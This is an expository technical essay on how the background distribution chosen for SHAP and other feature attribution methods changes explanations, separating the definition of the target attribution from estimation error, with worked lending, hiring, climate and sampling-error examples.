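# Comparing explanation methods that differ only in their background: separating the definition from the implementation

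## Backgrounds, explanation definitions and the algorithms that compute them

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number, its attribution, for how much it moved the prediction away from a point of comparison. This point of comparison, called the background, is either one reference input or a whole population of inputs. The two most widely used families are Shapley-value methods and path methods. Shapley-value methods, of which SHAP is the best known, come from cooperative game theory. Path methods, such as Integrated Gradients, follow a neural network's output along a path from a reference input to the actual one. Both families require someone to choose a background, and a computer usually has to approximate the result.

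In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) trained a model to predict loan defaults from five features of loans from Lending Club, a US online lender. They assumed a threshold that accepts 15% of applications and examined a high-income applicant whom the model rejected with a score of 0.28. They explained this rejection once against all applicants and once against only the accepted ones.

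| | Against all applicants | Against accepted applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in the background | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |

An applicant who saw only the left-hand column would conclude that credit score, income and debt had nothing to do with the refusal, but according to the right-hand column all three contributed. US lenders face the same choice when they write refusal letters. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on these letters, *Comment for 1002.9*, lets a lender that uses a scoring system choose as its reasons the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below average. The lender can use either the average of all applicants or the average of those who scored at or slightly above the passing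 mark.

Explanations can also change when the comparison stays the same. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a loan refusal by a neural network trained on the German Credit dataset. One run of their explanation software ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest. A second run, with the same trained model and the same applicant, ranked savings, checking account status and credit history highest. Only the random sampling inside the software differed between the two runs.

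In the Lending Club case, nearly all of the difference between the explanation against all applicants and the one against accepted applicants comes from the change of background rather than from the computation. Merrick and Taly's 95% confidence intervals extend at most 0.0007 on either side of the estimates, while three of the attributions moved by 0.02 or 0.03. Rounding the table to two decimals introduces more error than sampling does. With more features or a smaller sample, the two sources of difference can be much harder to separate, and separating them requires exact definitions of what the software is trying to compute.

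### Coalitions, value functions and the Shapley formula

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which is based on the Shapley value. Lloyd Shapley devised this value in the early 1950s to divide the proceeds of a joint enterprise among its participants. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Each employee's fair share is a weighted average of the extra profit they add to every possible group of colleagues. For a model's prediction, the features correspond to the employees and the model's output corresponds to the profit.

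A coalition is a subset of features that keep their actual values. The remaining features count as absent, but most models cannot run on half an input, so something has to fill the gaps. This is the job of the background. The value function $v$ turns each coalition $S$ into a number:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,\,R_{\text{rest}})\big]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ is the input whose prediction needs explaining, and $x_S$ contains the values of $x$ on the features in $S$. $R$ is a reference input drawn at random from the background, $R_{\text{rest}}$ contains its values on the features outside $S$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over such draws. To find the value of the coalition that contains only income, we keep the refused applicant's income, take the other four features from a random member of the background, run the model on the combined input, and average the predictions over many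 members. The value of the empty coalition is the average prediction over the background, and the value of the full coalition is the prediction $f(x)$.

A background that consists of a single reference input is called a baseline, and it requires no averaging. Even very simple explanations use a baseline. Chen and colleagues point out that explaining a linear model by multiplying each coefficient by the feature's value implicitly compares the input with an input of zeros.

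With the value function in place, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big)$$

where $D$ is the set of all $d$ features and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The bracket on the right holds the change in value when feature $i$ joins coalition $S$. The fraction is the weight of that change. Suppose the features join one at a time in a random order: the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ have joined before $i$ does. The attribution is therefore the average effect of adding the feature, over all orders of joining.

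In a toy example from Merrick and Taly, a moving company's model outputs 1 ("hire") for applicants who are male and good at lifting, and 0 for everybody else. In the applicant population, 50% are men who lift well, 40% are men who do not, and 10% are women who do not. Suppose we explain the output for a man who lifts well, using this population as the background. The empty coalition has value 0.5, the average output. Fixing "male" leaves the value at 0.5, because half of the population lifts well, and fixing "good lifter" raises it to 0.9, because 90% are men. Fixing both gives 1. The attribution of "male" is the mean of 0.5 − 0.5 and 1 − 0.9, which is 0.05, and that of "good lifter" is the mean of 0.9 − 0.5 and 1 − 0.5, which is 0.45. If the background is instead a single baseline, a woman who does not lift well, every coalition except the full one has value 0, and each feature's attribution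 is 0.5. Neither calculation uses sampling or approximation, so the difference comes entirely from the change of background.

In both calculations the attributions add up to the prediction minus the reference prediction: 0.05 + 0.45 = 1 − 0.5, and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 − 0. This property is completeness, which game theorists call efficiency. In general

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i=f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(R)]$$

and for a baseline the last term is simply the model's output at that baseline. Completeness already forces part of the difference in the lending example. Against all applicants there is 0.28 − 0.14 = 0.14 to distribute among the five features, and against accepted applicants there is 0.23, so the two sets of attributions could not have been identical. (The columns of the table fall short of these totals by 0.01 because of rounding.)

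The formula also shows that, for a scorecard that adds up points factor by factor, the two methods in the US commentary rank Shapley values with two different backgrounds. In such a scorecard, a factor changes the value by the same amount whichever coalition it joins. That amount is the applicant's points on the factor minus the average points in the background, which is the shortfall lenders look for under the commentary.

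In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduce Integrated Gradients, which follows a straight line from a baseline, such as an all-black image, to the actual input and accumulates each feature's effect on the output along the way. They use a baseline because blaming a cause implies a comparison with its absence. Like the Shapley value, Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, but the two can disagree at the same baseline. For a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first number, while the Shapley value splits it equally.

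### The target attribution and its estimator

The model, input, background and formula together determine a single number, the target attribution, whether or not a computer can calculate it. An estimator is an algorithm that approximates this number.

Approximation is necessary because $d$ features form $2^d$ coalitions. Five features form 32, which a computer can enumerate quickly. The 16 features that Hwang and colleagues use from German Credit form 65,536. With a background of 100 rows, a full calculation for one applicant then takes about 6.5 million model evaluations. Most software evaluates only some coalitions and fills in absent features from only some background rows.

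Chen and colleagues sort 24 algorithms by how they remove features, which is part of the definition, and by how they make the sum tractable, which is part of the estimation. *RelShap* (2026) similarly separates definition from estimation. It restricts which background rows and coalitions are admissible, and the values can then be calculated exactly or with any estimator. The target depends on these restrictions, but not on whether all the admissible coalitions are evaluated or only 1,000 of them.

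Estimators differ in the errors they make. KernelSHAP, the general-purpose estimator in the SHAP software, samples coalitions and fits a weighted linear regression to their values, so its results vary from run to run. Interventional TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to compute the attributions exactly for a given set of background rows. DeepSHAP, made for neural networks, returns the same numbers every time, but Chen and colleagues classify it as biased, meaning that those numbers need not equal the target, so its stable output is not evidence of accuracy. Completeness is also poor evidence of accuracy, because KernelSHAP constrains its regression so that the attributions have the correct sum even when sampling error has divided that sum badly among the features.

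Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, measured KernelSHAP's bias and variance separately. They ran it 250 times on one prediction from a census income dataset and compared the results with values from a run long enough to converge. The average squared distance from the converged values splits into variance, the scatter of the runs around their own average, and squared bias, the squared distance of that average from the converged values. Variance made up nearly all of the error, so random error is the main concern for KernelSHAP. The same was true for more predictions and two other datasets. The result does not carry over to an estimator like DeepSHAP, which has no scatter.

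### What an observed difference consists of

The same split applies to a comparison of two methods. Let A and B be two methods that differ on paper only in their background. Write $\hat\phi$ for the attribution that the software reports for some feature and $\phi$ for the target. Let $b$ be the systematic error, meaning the average report over endless reruns minus the target, and let $\varepsilon$ be the random error, the amount by which this particular run departs from that average. Each report is then $\phi+b+\varepsilon$, and subtraction gives

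$$\hat\phi^{A}-\hat\phi^{B}=\underbrace{(\phi^{A}-\phi^{B})}_{\text{targets}}+\underbrace{(b^{A}-b^{B})}_{\text{systematic errors}}+\underbrace{(\varepsilon^{A}-\varepsilon^{B})}_{\text{random errors}}$$

For any estimator whose reports have an average, the average difference between its reports under two backgrounds is, by definition, the difference of targets, $\phi^{A}-\phi^{B}$, plus the difference in the estimator's bias. A fair comparison of the backgrounds must estimate the difference of targets, but the software shows only the difference between reports.

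Averaging the reports of many independent runs shrinks the random errors towards zero but leaves the systematic errors unchanged. Using the same algorithm for both backgrounds is not enough either, because its systematic error may depend on the background, in which case the two errors do not cancel. Errors can also hide a real difference between the targets, since two reports may agree because the difference between their errors offsets it.

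*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) reports a check of this kind, for attribution rules instead of backgrounds. Its proposed rule, DAG-SHAP, came closer to a benchmark than its competitors, and the researchers tested whether sampling had produced the advantage. They ran every method twice on each data point, with 200 random feature orders each time, and used the average gap between the two runs as a measure of approximation error. After they allowed for this error, DAG-SHAP still came closest on every dataset and model. This is reasonable evidence that random error does not explain the advantage, but it cannot rule out systematic error, which recurs in both runs and therefore does not appear in the gap between them.

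In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) found that six explanation methods often disagreed across four datasets, and 21 of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had encountered such disagreements at work. Different targets, systematic errors and random errors can all produce the same pair of conflicting rankings, so the rankings alone do not show why two methods disagree.

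### Two views of the background

How to read the decomposition depends on what a background is taken to be. One view is that it is a computational setting. The SHAP software documentation describes the background as the dataset "to use for integrating out features". For small problems, this can be the whole training set; for larger ones, the documentation suggests considering a single reference value or a k-means summary, which replaces many rows with a few cluster centres. The method's history also suggests this view. According to Chen and colleagues, Lundberg and Lee first defined the value of a coalition using the inputs expected given the known features. Because that expectation was hard to compute, they suggested drawing absent features without regard to the known ones, so filling gaps from a common pool of rows began as a practical shortcut.

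On the other view, the background is part of the question. Merrick and Taly object to treating it as an "implementation detail" and want the person asking for the explanation to choose the references deliberately. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) likewise derives the background dataset from the contrast the user has in mind. Watson (2021), in *Rational Shapley Values*, imagines a borrower with an average credit score who asks why it was not higher, or who wants to be compared only with people of similar age and income. An explanation computed against the general population answers neither request. Watson writes that each of three common ways to draw the absent features is "the right answer to a different question".

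The mathematics favours this second view. The Shapley value owes much of its reputation to a theorem showing that it is the only division with certain desirable properties, including completeness. But the theorem takes the value function as given, and the background is part of that function. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) therefore finds many Shapley values despite the uniqueness result. Recent work largely accepts this point. Hwang and colleagues treat the background distribution as part of the quantity to be estimated. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes what SHAP estimates as a contribution relative to a baseline or distribution that the analyst defines. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, hold that attributions have meaning only relative to assumptions of this sort.

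The computational view is partly right, since an analyst who uses 1,000 random training rows instead of 100 is still asking the same question. The background is the distribution an analyst chooses based on what they want to know, while the background sample is the finite set of rows used to represent it in the computation. As random samples from the training data grow, the explanations computed from them approach the same values, but using more rows or model evaluations does not make explanations against accepted applicants approach those against all applicants.

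A k-means summary can be part of the explanation's definition or its implementation, depending on which background the analyst intends. If the analyst wants an explanation against the full training data, the summary's departure from that data is a systematic error. If the analyst wants a comparison with the cluster centres, the centres are the background, and using them introduces no error. The software reports the same numbers in both cases, so the analyst must specify the intended background before anyone can divide an observed difference into its three terms.

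## How a change of background changes the exact attributions

When a model has only a few features, a computer can evaluate every coalition against every reference input. Doing so makes the systematic and random errors zero, so any difference between two sets of attributions is a difference between their targets. The moving company's hiring model is small enough for this because its two features form only four coalitions. Merrick and Taly use it to compare the backgrounds built into several existing methods.

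### One hiring decision against three backgrounds

We again explain the model's output of 1 for a man who lifts well. KernelSHAP uses the applicant population as the background, which gives the attributions of 0.05 and 0.45 already calculated. QII, an older Shapley-value method, draws each absent feature separately from its own distribution, so 90% of the references are men and 50% lift well, independently of sex. Another, IME, draws absent features from a uniform distribution, so all four combinations are equally common.

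| | Applicant population | Independent features | Uniform distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value with neither feature fixed | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Value with only "male" fixed | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Value with only "good lifter" fixed | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Value with both fixed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution of "male" | 0.050 | 0.075 | 0.375 |
| Attribution of "good lifter" | 0.450 | 0.475 | 0.375 |

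With independent features, "male" adds 0.05 if it is added first and 0.10 if it is added second, an average of 0.075. "Good lifter" adds 0.45 if it is added first and 0.50 if it is added second, an average of 0.475. Under the uniform distribution, each feature adds 0.25 or 0.50, an average of 0.375.

The columns for the population and for independent features differ in a single coalition value, the one with neither feature fixed. The link between the features matters only there, because when one feature is absent, the value depends only on that feature's own distribution, which is the same in both columns. In the real population every good lifter is a man, so half of the applicants meet both conditions. Without the link, only 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of the references do, and the lower starting value adds 0.025 to each attribution. The uniform distribution makes a much larger difference, because the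 share of men falls from 90% to 50%. The attribution of "male" is then 7.5 times as large as under the population.

Merrick and Taly find the unequal attributions counterintuitive, since the model treats its two inputs symmetrically and the applicant has both qualities. The attributions differ because being male is common in the population and lifting well is less so. Whether this is a fault depends on what the attributions are used for. In a pool that is 90% male, being male does little to explain why this man scored above the average applicant. But an auditor looking for sex discrimination needs to know that the model never recommends a woman, and could easily overlook an attribution of 0.05 to being male.

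None of these backgrounds can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. If the company's model hired every man regardless of lifting ability, the attribution of "good lifter" would be exactly zero in all three columns, while that of "male" would be 0.10, 0.10 and 0.50. Changing an ignored feature never changes the output, so it adds nothing to any coalition. (This guarantee fails for value functions that draw the absent features conditionally on the known ones.)

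### Attributions as averages over single references

All three pairs of attributions are averages of the same few numbers. Let $\phi_i(r)$ be the attribution of feature $i$ against a single reference input $r$, and let $v_r(S)=f(x_S,r_{\text{rest}})$ be the corresponding value function. For a background distribution, the value of a coalition is by definition the average $v(S)=\mathbb{E}[v_R(S)]$ over references $R$. Write $w_S$ for the Shapley weight of coalition $S$. Then

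$$\phi_i=\sum_S w_S\big(\mathbb{E}[v_R(S\cup\{i\})]-\mathbb{E}[v_R(S)]\big)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_S w_S\big(v_R(S\cup\{i\})-v_R(S)\big)\Big]=\mathbb{E}[\phi_i(R)]$$

where the sums run over all coalitions without $i$. The average can move outside the sum because the weights depend only on the sizes of the coalitions and are the same for every reference. The attribution under a background is therefore the average of the attributions against its individual members.

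For the hiring model there are four possible references:

| Reference | Attribution of "male" | Attribution of "good lifter" | Share in population | Share if independent | Share if uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, not a good lifter | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10% | 5% | 25% |
| Woman, good lifter | 1 | 0 | 0% | 5% | 25% |
| Man, not a good lifter | 0 | 1 | 40% | 45% | 25% |
| Man, good lifter | 0 | 0 | 50% | 45% | 25% |

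For example, the applicant differs from a man who cannot lift only in lifting, so lifting gets all the credit. With the population as the background, "good lifter" receives 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 1 = 0.45, as before. Changing the background changes only the shares. In the table, the background with independent features gives 5% of its weight to women who lift well, although the population contains none.

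An attribution averaged over a background can hide large differences between references. Merrick and Taly explained why an income model gave a well-educated person a low chance of earning more than $50,000 a year. This person had no capital gains, like more than 90% of the people in the dataset. Capital gains received an attribution of −0.03 against the whole dataset but −0.79 against a uniform distribution, because a uniform draw almost never produces a gain of exactly zero, so nearly every reference had capital gains. When they grouped references from the dataset by the attributions they produced, they found the same effect in one group, which made up 4.4% of the data. Capital gains received −0.70 in that group and almost nothing in the other four. Since 0.044 × −0.70 is about −0.03, this small group accounts for practically the whole attribution against the dataset.

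Attributions with opposite signs can also cancel when averaged over references. For a prediction of 210 bicycle rentals in a particular hour, the time of day received an average attribution of only 3 rentals, even though it had the largest attribution in absolute size against more than 60% of the individual references. It averaged +140 in one group of references and −247 in another. Each group average is the exact attribution with that group as the background.

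Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019) also proved the averaging result in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*. They used it to correct DeepSHAP, which originally compared every input with a single reference, the mean of the inputs. An attribution computed against the average of the references generally differs from the average of the attributions computed against each reference, as shown below for a product of two features.

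### What the average prediction determines

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions under any background. For two backgrounds A and B, subtracting one sum from the other removes the prediction $f(x)$, which is the same in both:

$$\sum_i\phi_i^{A}-\sum_i\phi_i^{B}=\mathbb{E}_B[f(R)]-\mathbb{E}_A[f(R)]$$

The summed attributions therefore differ by exactly the difference in mean predictions, with the sign reversed. For the hiring model, the mean prediction is 0.50 over the population and 0.25 under the uniform distribution, so the attributions sum to 0.50 and 0.75 respectively. In *We need to explain our explanations*, Pliatsika states this relation as a lemma and notes that the difference may be negligible between unbiased samples of the same data but becomes large when someone selects a background for a purpose. For example, the attributions for a student's grade can change sign when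 the background changes from students who failed to students with the highest mark.

A model that simply adds its inputs shows how far this can go. Geada, Teofili and colleagues (2021), in *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit*, explain the sum of four numbers at the input (1, 2, 3, 4). Against a baseline of zeros, the attributions are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Now let the background be uniform between 0 and 10 for each number. As in the lenders' scorecard, each feature's attribution is its value minus its background mean, here 5, so the exact attributions are −4, −3, −2 and −1. Every sign has changed, and the feature with the largest attribution in absolute size now has the smallest. The totals are 10 and −10, and their difference of 20 is the mean prediction under the uniform background. (With 100 random draws, Geada and colleagues obtained −3.85, −3.23, −2.34 and −0.93.)

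They judge the negative attributions less intuitive and a poor reflection of how the model works. But the attributions are correct as a comparison with the background, because all four inputs lie below their background means, the first by the most. The zero baseline suits this model because adding zero obviously has no effect, and few real models have such a clear neutral value.

Two backgrounds with the same mean prediction always give attributions with the same total, but the individual attributions can still differ. For example, the output to be explained might be 4, from the model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the input (2, 2). The model's output is 0 at both of the baselines (0, 0) and (1, 0).

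| | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Value with neither feature fixed | 0 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 0 = 0 |
| Value with only $x_1$ fixed | 2 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 0 = 0 |
| Value with only $x_2$ fixed | 0 × 2 = 0 | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| Value with both fixed | 2 × 2 = 4 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Attribution of $x_1$ | (0 + 4)/2 = 2 | (0 + 2)/2 = 1 |
| Attribution of $x_2$ | (0 + 4)/2 = 2 | (2 + 4)/2 = 3 |

More generally, every baseline of the form $(r,0)$ has an output of 0 and gives attributions of $2-r$ and $2+r$. With $r=3$ they are −1 and 5, so the reference prediction does not determine the sign of an attribution. Completeness constrains only the empty and the full coalition, so with 16 features the other 65,534 coalition values can still vary with the background. *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (Hentschel, 2026) makes the same point and proposes drawing references only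 from observations whose predictions are close to the average.

The product also shows why the mean input cannot replace a distribution of references. Suppose half of the references are (2, 0) and half are (0, 2). Their attributions are (0, 4) and (4, 0), which average to (2, 2). Using the mean reference, (1, 1), as the baseline gives (1.5, 1.5) instead. The totals also differ, because the model outputs 0 for both references but 1 for their mean.

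Some changes of background hardly affect the attributions. For a model of California house prices, Geada and colleagues found very similar attributions whether the background was a random sample, a set of cluster centres or all 16,512 training rows. The attributions changed markedly only when the background consisted of inputs generated so that the model predicted roughly the lowest price in the data. Nearly all the attributions were then positive, because almost anything about a house raises its price above the minimum. *RelShap* likewise treats the effect of choosing the training data or the full dataset as negligible as long as the two have similar distributions.

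### Choosing a background by asking a question

Merrick and Taly make the choice of background an explicit step in a procedure they call "formulate, approximate, explain". The analyst first *formulates* a contrastive question, which specifies the references. If grading software gives an essay a B+, for instance, they suggest comparing it with essays that received an A−, the next grade up, instead of with all submissions. The analyst then *approximates* the attributions against references drawn from the chosen distribution. Finally, the analyst *explains* the prediction by summarising these attributions, for example by their mean (with a confidence interval if the references are a sample) or by groups like those in the income example.

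The order of the steps matters because the target is defined before any approximation begins. The emphasis on contrast comes from psychology, where several researchers have argued that people explain a surprising outcome by comparing it with a normal one.

A sceptic can object that this gives the analyst too much power, because attributions that depend so heavily on a choice made outside the model may reveal more about the analyst than about the model, and no background seems correct. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) attributes the difficulty to the fact that no input simply means "absent". A baseline has to be a valid input, so a black pixel can stand for missing information or for something black. The paper calls the usual baseline of zero "reasonable, although arbitrary". The mean input is no clear improvement because,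 as Sarpong and Commey note, it can be highly atypical even when it lies near the data. According to *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025), the dependence on baselines has limited the use of these methods in critical fields, and nobody has proposed a general solution. *RelShap* also cites earlier work in which manipulating the background substantially distorted SHAP explanations.

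Watson answers with pragmatism, which judges an explanation by who requests it and for what purpose. For example, a refused borrower deciding whether to sue for discrimination needs different information from one deciding whether to seek more education or a higher income. Watson rejects both "objectivism", which holds that an explanation's quality does not depend on its context, and "relativism", which holds that any explanation is as good as any other.

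An analyst who uses a method with no background setting is still choosing a background. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) points out that methods that multiply inputs by gradients imply a baseline of zero, and that the meaning of zero depends on how the data were prepared. If the inputs are standardised departures from the long-term climate, zero means average weather.

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, show that different questions can have different, equally legitimate answers. They trained a neural network to estimate the global mean temperature due to external influences, such as greenhouse gases and solar radiation, from a map of one year's temperatures in a climate simulation. For the simulated year 2022, the network estimated 15.4°C, and they explained this estimate against four baselines.

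| Baseline map | Network's output | Total to attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | about 0°C | 15.4°C |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | 1.3°C |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C |

With the map of zeros as the baseline, the attributions were concentrated between 55° south and 55° north, where the planet stores most of its heat. With the 1850–1880 baseline, many regions in the deep tropics lost their importance, and areas such as the Himalayas, eastern Asia and the Southern Ocean stood out. The two results are compatible because tropical heat distinguishes the Earth from a planet at 0°C but does much less to distinguish 2022 from the nineteenth century. The approximation is unlikely to have caused the change, because Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP gave almost identical maps at each baseline. One weakness of the zero baseline is that the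 network was not trained on any such map, so its response there is an extrapolation.

Watson's reply works only if the question is specific enough. According to *Explainable AI for survival analysis* (2024), the standard Shapley question asks how far a feature moved the prediction away from the average prediction. Many backgrounds share the same average prediction, so this question doesn't single one out. In the product example, "Why 4 instead of 0?" fits both baselines, yet their attributions differ: (2, 2) and (1, 3). To determine a target, the question must also specify which inputs to compare with, as in a medical example from the 2019 paper by Chen and colleagues. Compared with the general population, a 67-year-old man's predicted risk of death is high mainly because of his age and sex. Neither matters when he is compared with men over 60, and he may have no cause for concern.

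A model and an input alone do not determine a correct background. If an analyst asks about a specific population, that population determines the background, and attributions computed against it can be right or wrong. If the question could refer to several populations, the analyst can compute attributions against each and check whether the conclusion changes.

### Counterfactual SHAP

A rejected loan applicant may want to know what would have to change for the lender to say yes. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* introduces a method, Counterfactual SHAP, with a background designed for this purpose. A counterfactual is an input close to the actual one for which the model makes the opposite decision. Let $C(x)$ be a uniform distribution over a set of counterfactuals for the applicant $x$. The method computes ordinary Shapley values with

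$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{R\sim C(x)}\big[f(x_S,R_{\text{rest}})\big]$$

It also assigns each feature a direction, which is up if the average counterfactual has a higher value than the applicant and down if it has a lower one. In the experiments, $C(x)$ consisted of the 100 training rows closest to the applicant among those with the opposite decision.

The background determines whom an applicant is compared with. If it is the full training set, the attributions show what distinguishes the applicant from borrowers in general. If it is the set of all accepted applicants, they show what distinguishes the applicant from successful ones, however different their circumstances. Counterfactual SHAP shows what distinguishes the applicant from similar people whom the model accepted. In an illustration with two features, one feature counts in a rejected applicant's favour when the background is the training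 set, but is the main reason for the rejection when the background is the counterfactuals.

The Shapley formula is unchanged and completeness still holds, but the background now differs between applicants. If two applicants each have an attribution of 0.1 for income, the two values are relative to different comparison groups, so ranking applicants by them is risky.

A list of the features that differ between an applicant and a counterfactual would be a simpler explanation than Shapley values, but it would not show how much each feature contributes to the decision. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (Albini, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the decision is positive if feature 1 is present together with either feature 2 or both features 3 and 4. The counterfactual removes these four features and a fifth that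 the model ignores. Counting changes would give each of the five a share of 1/5. The Shapley values are 7/12, 3/12, 1/12, 1/12 and 0, so feature 1, which is indispensable, gets the largest share and the irrelevant fifth feature gets none.

In this example the researchers explain the yes-or-no decision instead of the model's score, which also changes the value function. Comparing an explanation of the score against the training set with an explanation of the decision against counterfactuals would mix the two changes. Pliatsika separates them in the grading case. Choosing students with an A− as references determines which feature values replace the missing ones, while replacing the grade with whether the student received an A− determines the outcome being explained.

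The evaluation of Counterfactual SHAP has a similar complication. It used data on home-equity credit, Lending Club loans and wine quality, with TreeSHAP as the estimator. It simulated users who changed only the features with the highest attributions, in the recommended direction, until the model reversed its decision. On all three datasets, Counterfactual SHAP led to the easier change more often than SHAP did with either the training set or examples from the opposite class as the background. But Counterfactual SHAP gave each individual separate directions, while the other methods used one direction per feature for the whole dataset, based on the feature's correlation with the outcome. A wrong direction can make a change harder or useless even when the attributions are sound. The advantage therefore reflects the combined effect of background and directions. Measuring the effect of the background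 alone would require giving every method the same directions.

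## Error from representing the background by a finite sample

The computation rarely uses all of the background an analyst has chosen, because the software runs the model on every combination of a coalition and a background row, and the running time grows in proportion to the number of rows. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics card to explain 9,000 predictions against 100 background rows from Give Me Some Credit, a credit-scoring dataset with ten features. That is 102,400 model evaluations and about ten seconds per borrower. Using all 36,000 training rows would take almost an hour per borrower at the same speed.

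A hundred rows is also the point at which the SHAP software starts to warn about the size of the background. *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) quotes the warning "Using 110 background data samples could cause slower run times". The message recommends using a random sample or a k-means summary instead, and some of the package's explainers cut the background automatically. The usual figure of 100 therefore comes from concern about running time and is not guaranteed to be accurate enough for a particular model.

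### The standard error of an attribution

Suppose the software draws $K$ references $r_1,\dots,r_K$ independently from the background. An attribution against a background is the average of the attributions against its members, so the sample gives

$$\hat\phi_i=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\phi_i(r_k)$$

Each term has the target attribution $\phi_i$ as its expected value, and so does the average. Random sampling therefore adds no systematic error. Let $\sigma_i$ be the standard deviation of feature $i$'s attribution across the references in the background. The variances of independent terms add up, which gives

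$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_i)=\frac{1}{K^2}\cdot K\sigma_i^2=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{K},\qquad \text{standard error}=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{K}}$$

Halving the error takes four times as many rows. The standard deviation $s_i$ of the $K$ sampled attributions estimates the unknown $\sigma_i$, so $\hat\phi_i\pm1.96\,s_i/\sqrt{K}$ is an approximate 95% confidence interval. Merrick and Taly derive this interval and point out that it can be computed from the attributions already being averaged, without further Shapley calculations. If each reference also has its own random feature orders, the same formula covers the error from sampling those orders.

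Software usually draws rows without replacement from a training set of $N$ rows. This multiplies the variance by $(N-K)/(N-1)$, so if the training set is the intended background, the error is zero when the sample contains every row. If the intended background is a wider population, the training set is itself a sample, and the original formula applies.

The hiring model shows what the standard error means for a comparison of backgrounds. In the applicant population, the attribution of "male" is 0.5 against 10% of the references and 0 against the others, so its standard deviation is 0.15. With 100 references, the standard error is 0.015. Under the uniform distribution, the standard deviation is 0.41 and the standard error 0.041. The two targets, 0.05 and 0.375, differ by 0.325, more than seven times the standard error of the difference, which is

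$$\sqrt{0.015^2+0.041^2}\approx0.044$$

A hundred rows from each background would almost always be enough to detect this difference. Replacing the population with independent features changes the target much less, from 0.05 to 0.075. With 100 rows from each background, the standard error of that difference is 0.028, which is larger than the difference. An analyst would need about 490 rows from each to narrow the 95% interval to ±0.025. Whether 100 rows are enough therefore depends on the comparison as well as the model.

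In the bicycle-rental example from Merrick and Taly, 100 references do not even determine the sign of an attribution.

| | 95% interval with 100 references | 95% interval with the full test set |
|---|---|---|
| Hour of the day | −36 to 15 | 0.0 to 5.1 |
| Working day | −1 to 12 | 0.6 to 2.0 |

The first interval for the hour is 51 rentals wide, which implies a standard deviation of about 130 rentals across references, while the mean attribution is only 3. The test set contains hourly records from 2012, which had 8,784 hours. Using all of them as references instead of 100 should narrow the interval by a factor of about 9.4, close to the factor of 10 in the table. Even then, the interval would only just exclude negative values.

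The formula applies to one prediction of one fixed model. A global summary, such as a feature's mean absolute attribution over many predictions, needs a different calculation because taking absolute values stops random errors from cancelling. A feature whose target is zero for every prediction would still receive a positive score. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, construct confidence intervals for such summaries. Their target is based on the true relationship between features and outcome in the population, so their intervals must also account for the error in estimating that relationship.

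### Early measurements of sample size

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, provide early evidence of how much the number of background rows matters. They trained a neural network on intensive-care records from the MIMIC-III database to predict deaths in hospital, then explained its predictions for 13,476 admissions with DeepExplainer, the SHAP software's version of DeepSHAP. For each background size from 100 to 1,000 rows, they drew 100 random backgrounds and repeated all the explanations with each one. Since DeepSHAP makes no random draws of its own, the variation between repetitions comes from the choice of rows.

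With 1,000 background rows instead of 100, the variance of the attributions should fall to a tenth. For systolic blood pressure, the total variance over all admissions fell from 271 to 24, a factor of 11. Across the 21 variables, the factor ranged from 5 for heart rate to 23 for sodium.

The ranking of variables over all patients was less stable than one might expect from these numbers. A score for whether variables stayed in the same quarter of the ranking, where 1 means perfect agreement, rose from 0.87 with 100 rows to 0.92 with 1,000. A stricter score, which also requires neighbouring variables to keep their order, rose from 0.43 to 0.64. The most and least important variables kept their positions better than those in the middle. These results are for one network and one dataset, and the ranking sums over thousands of patients, so an explanation of a single prediction doesn't have the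 benefit of that summing.

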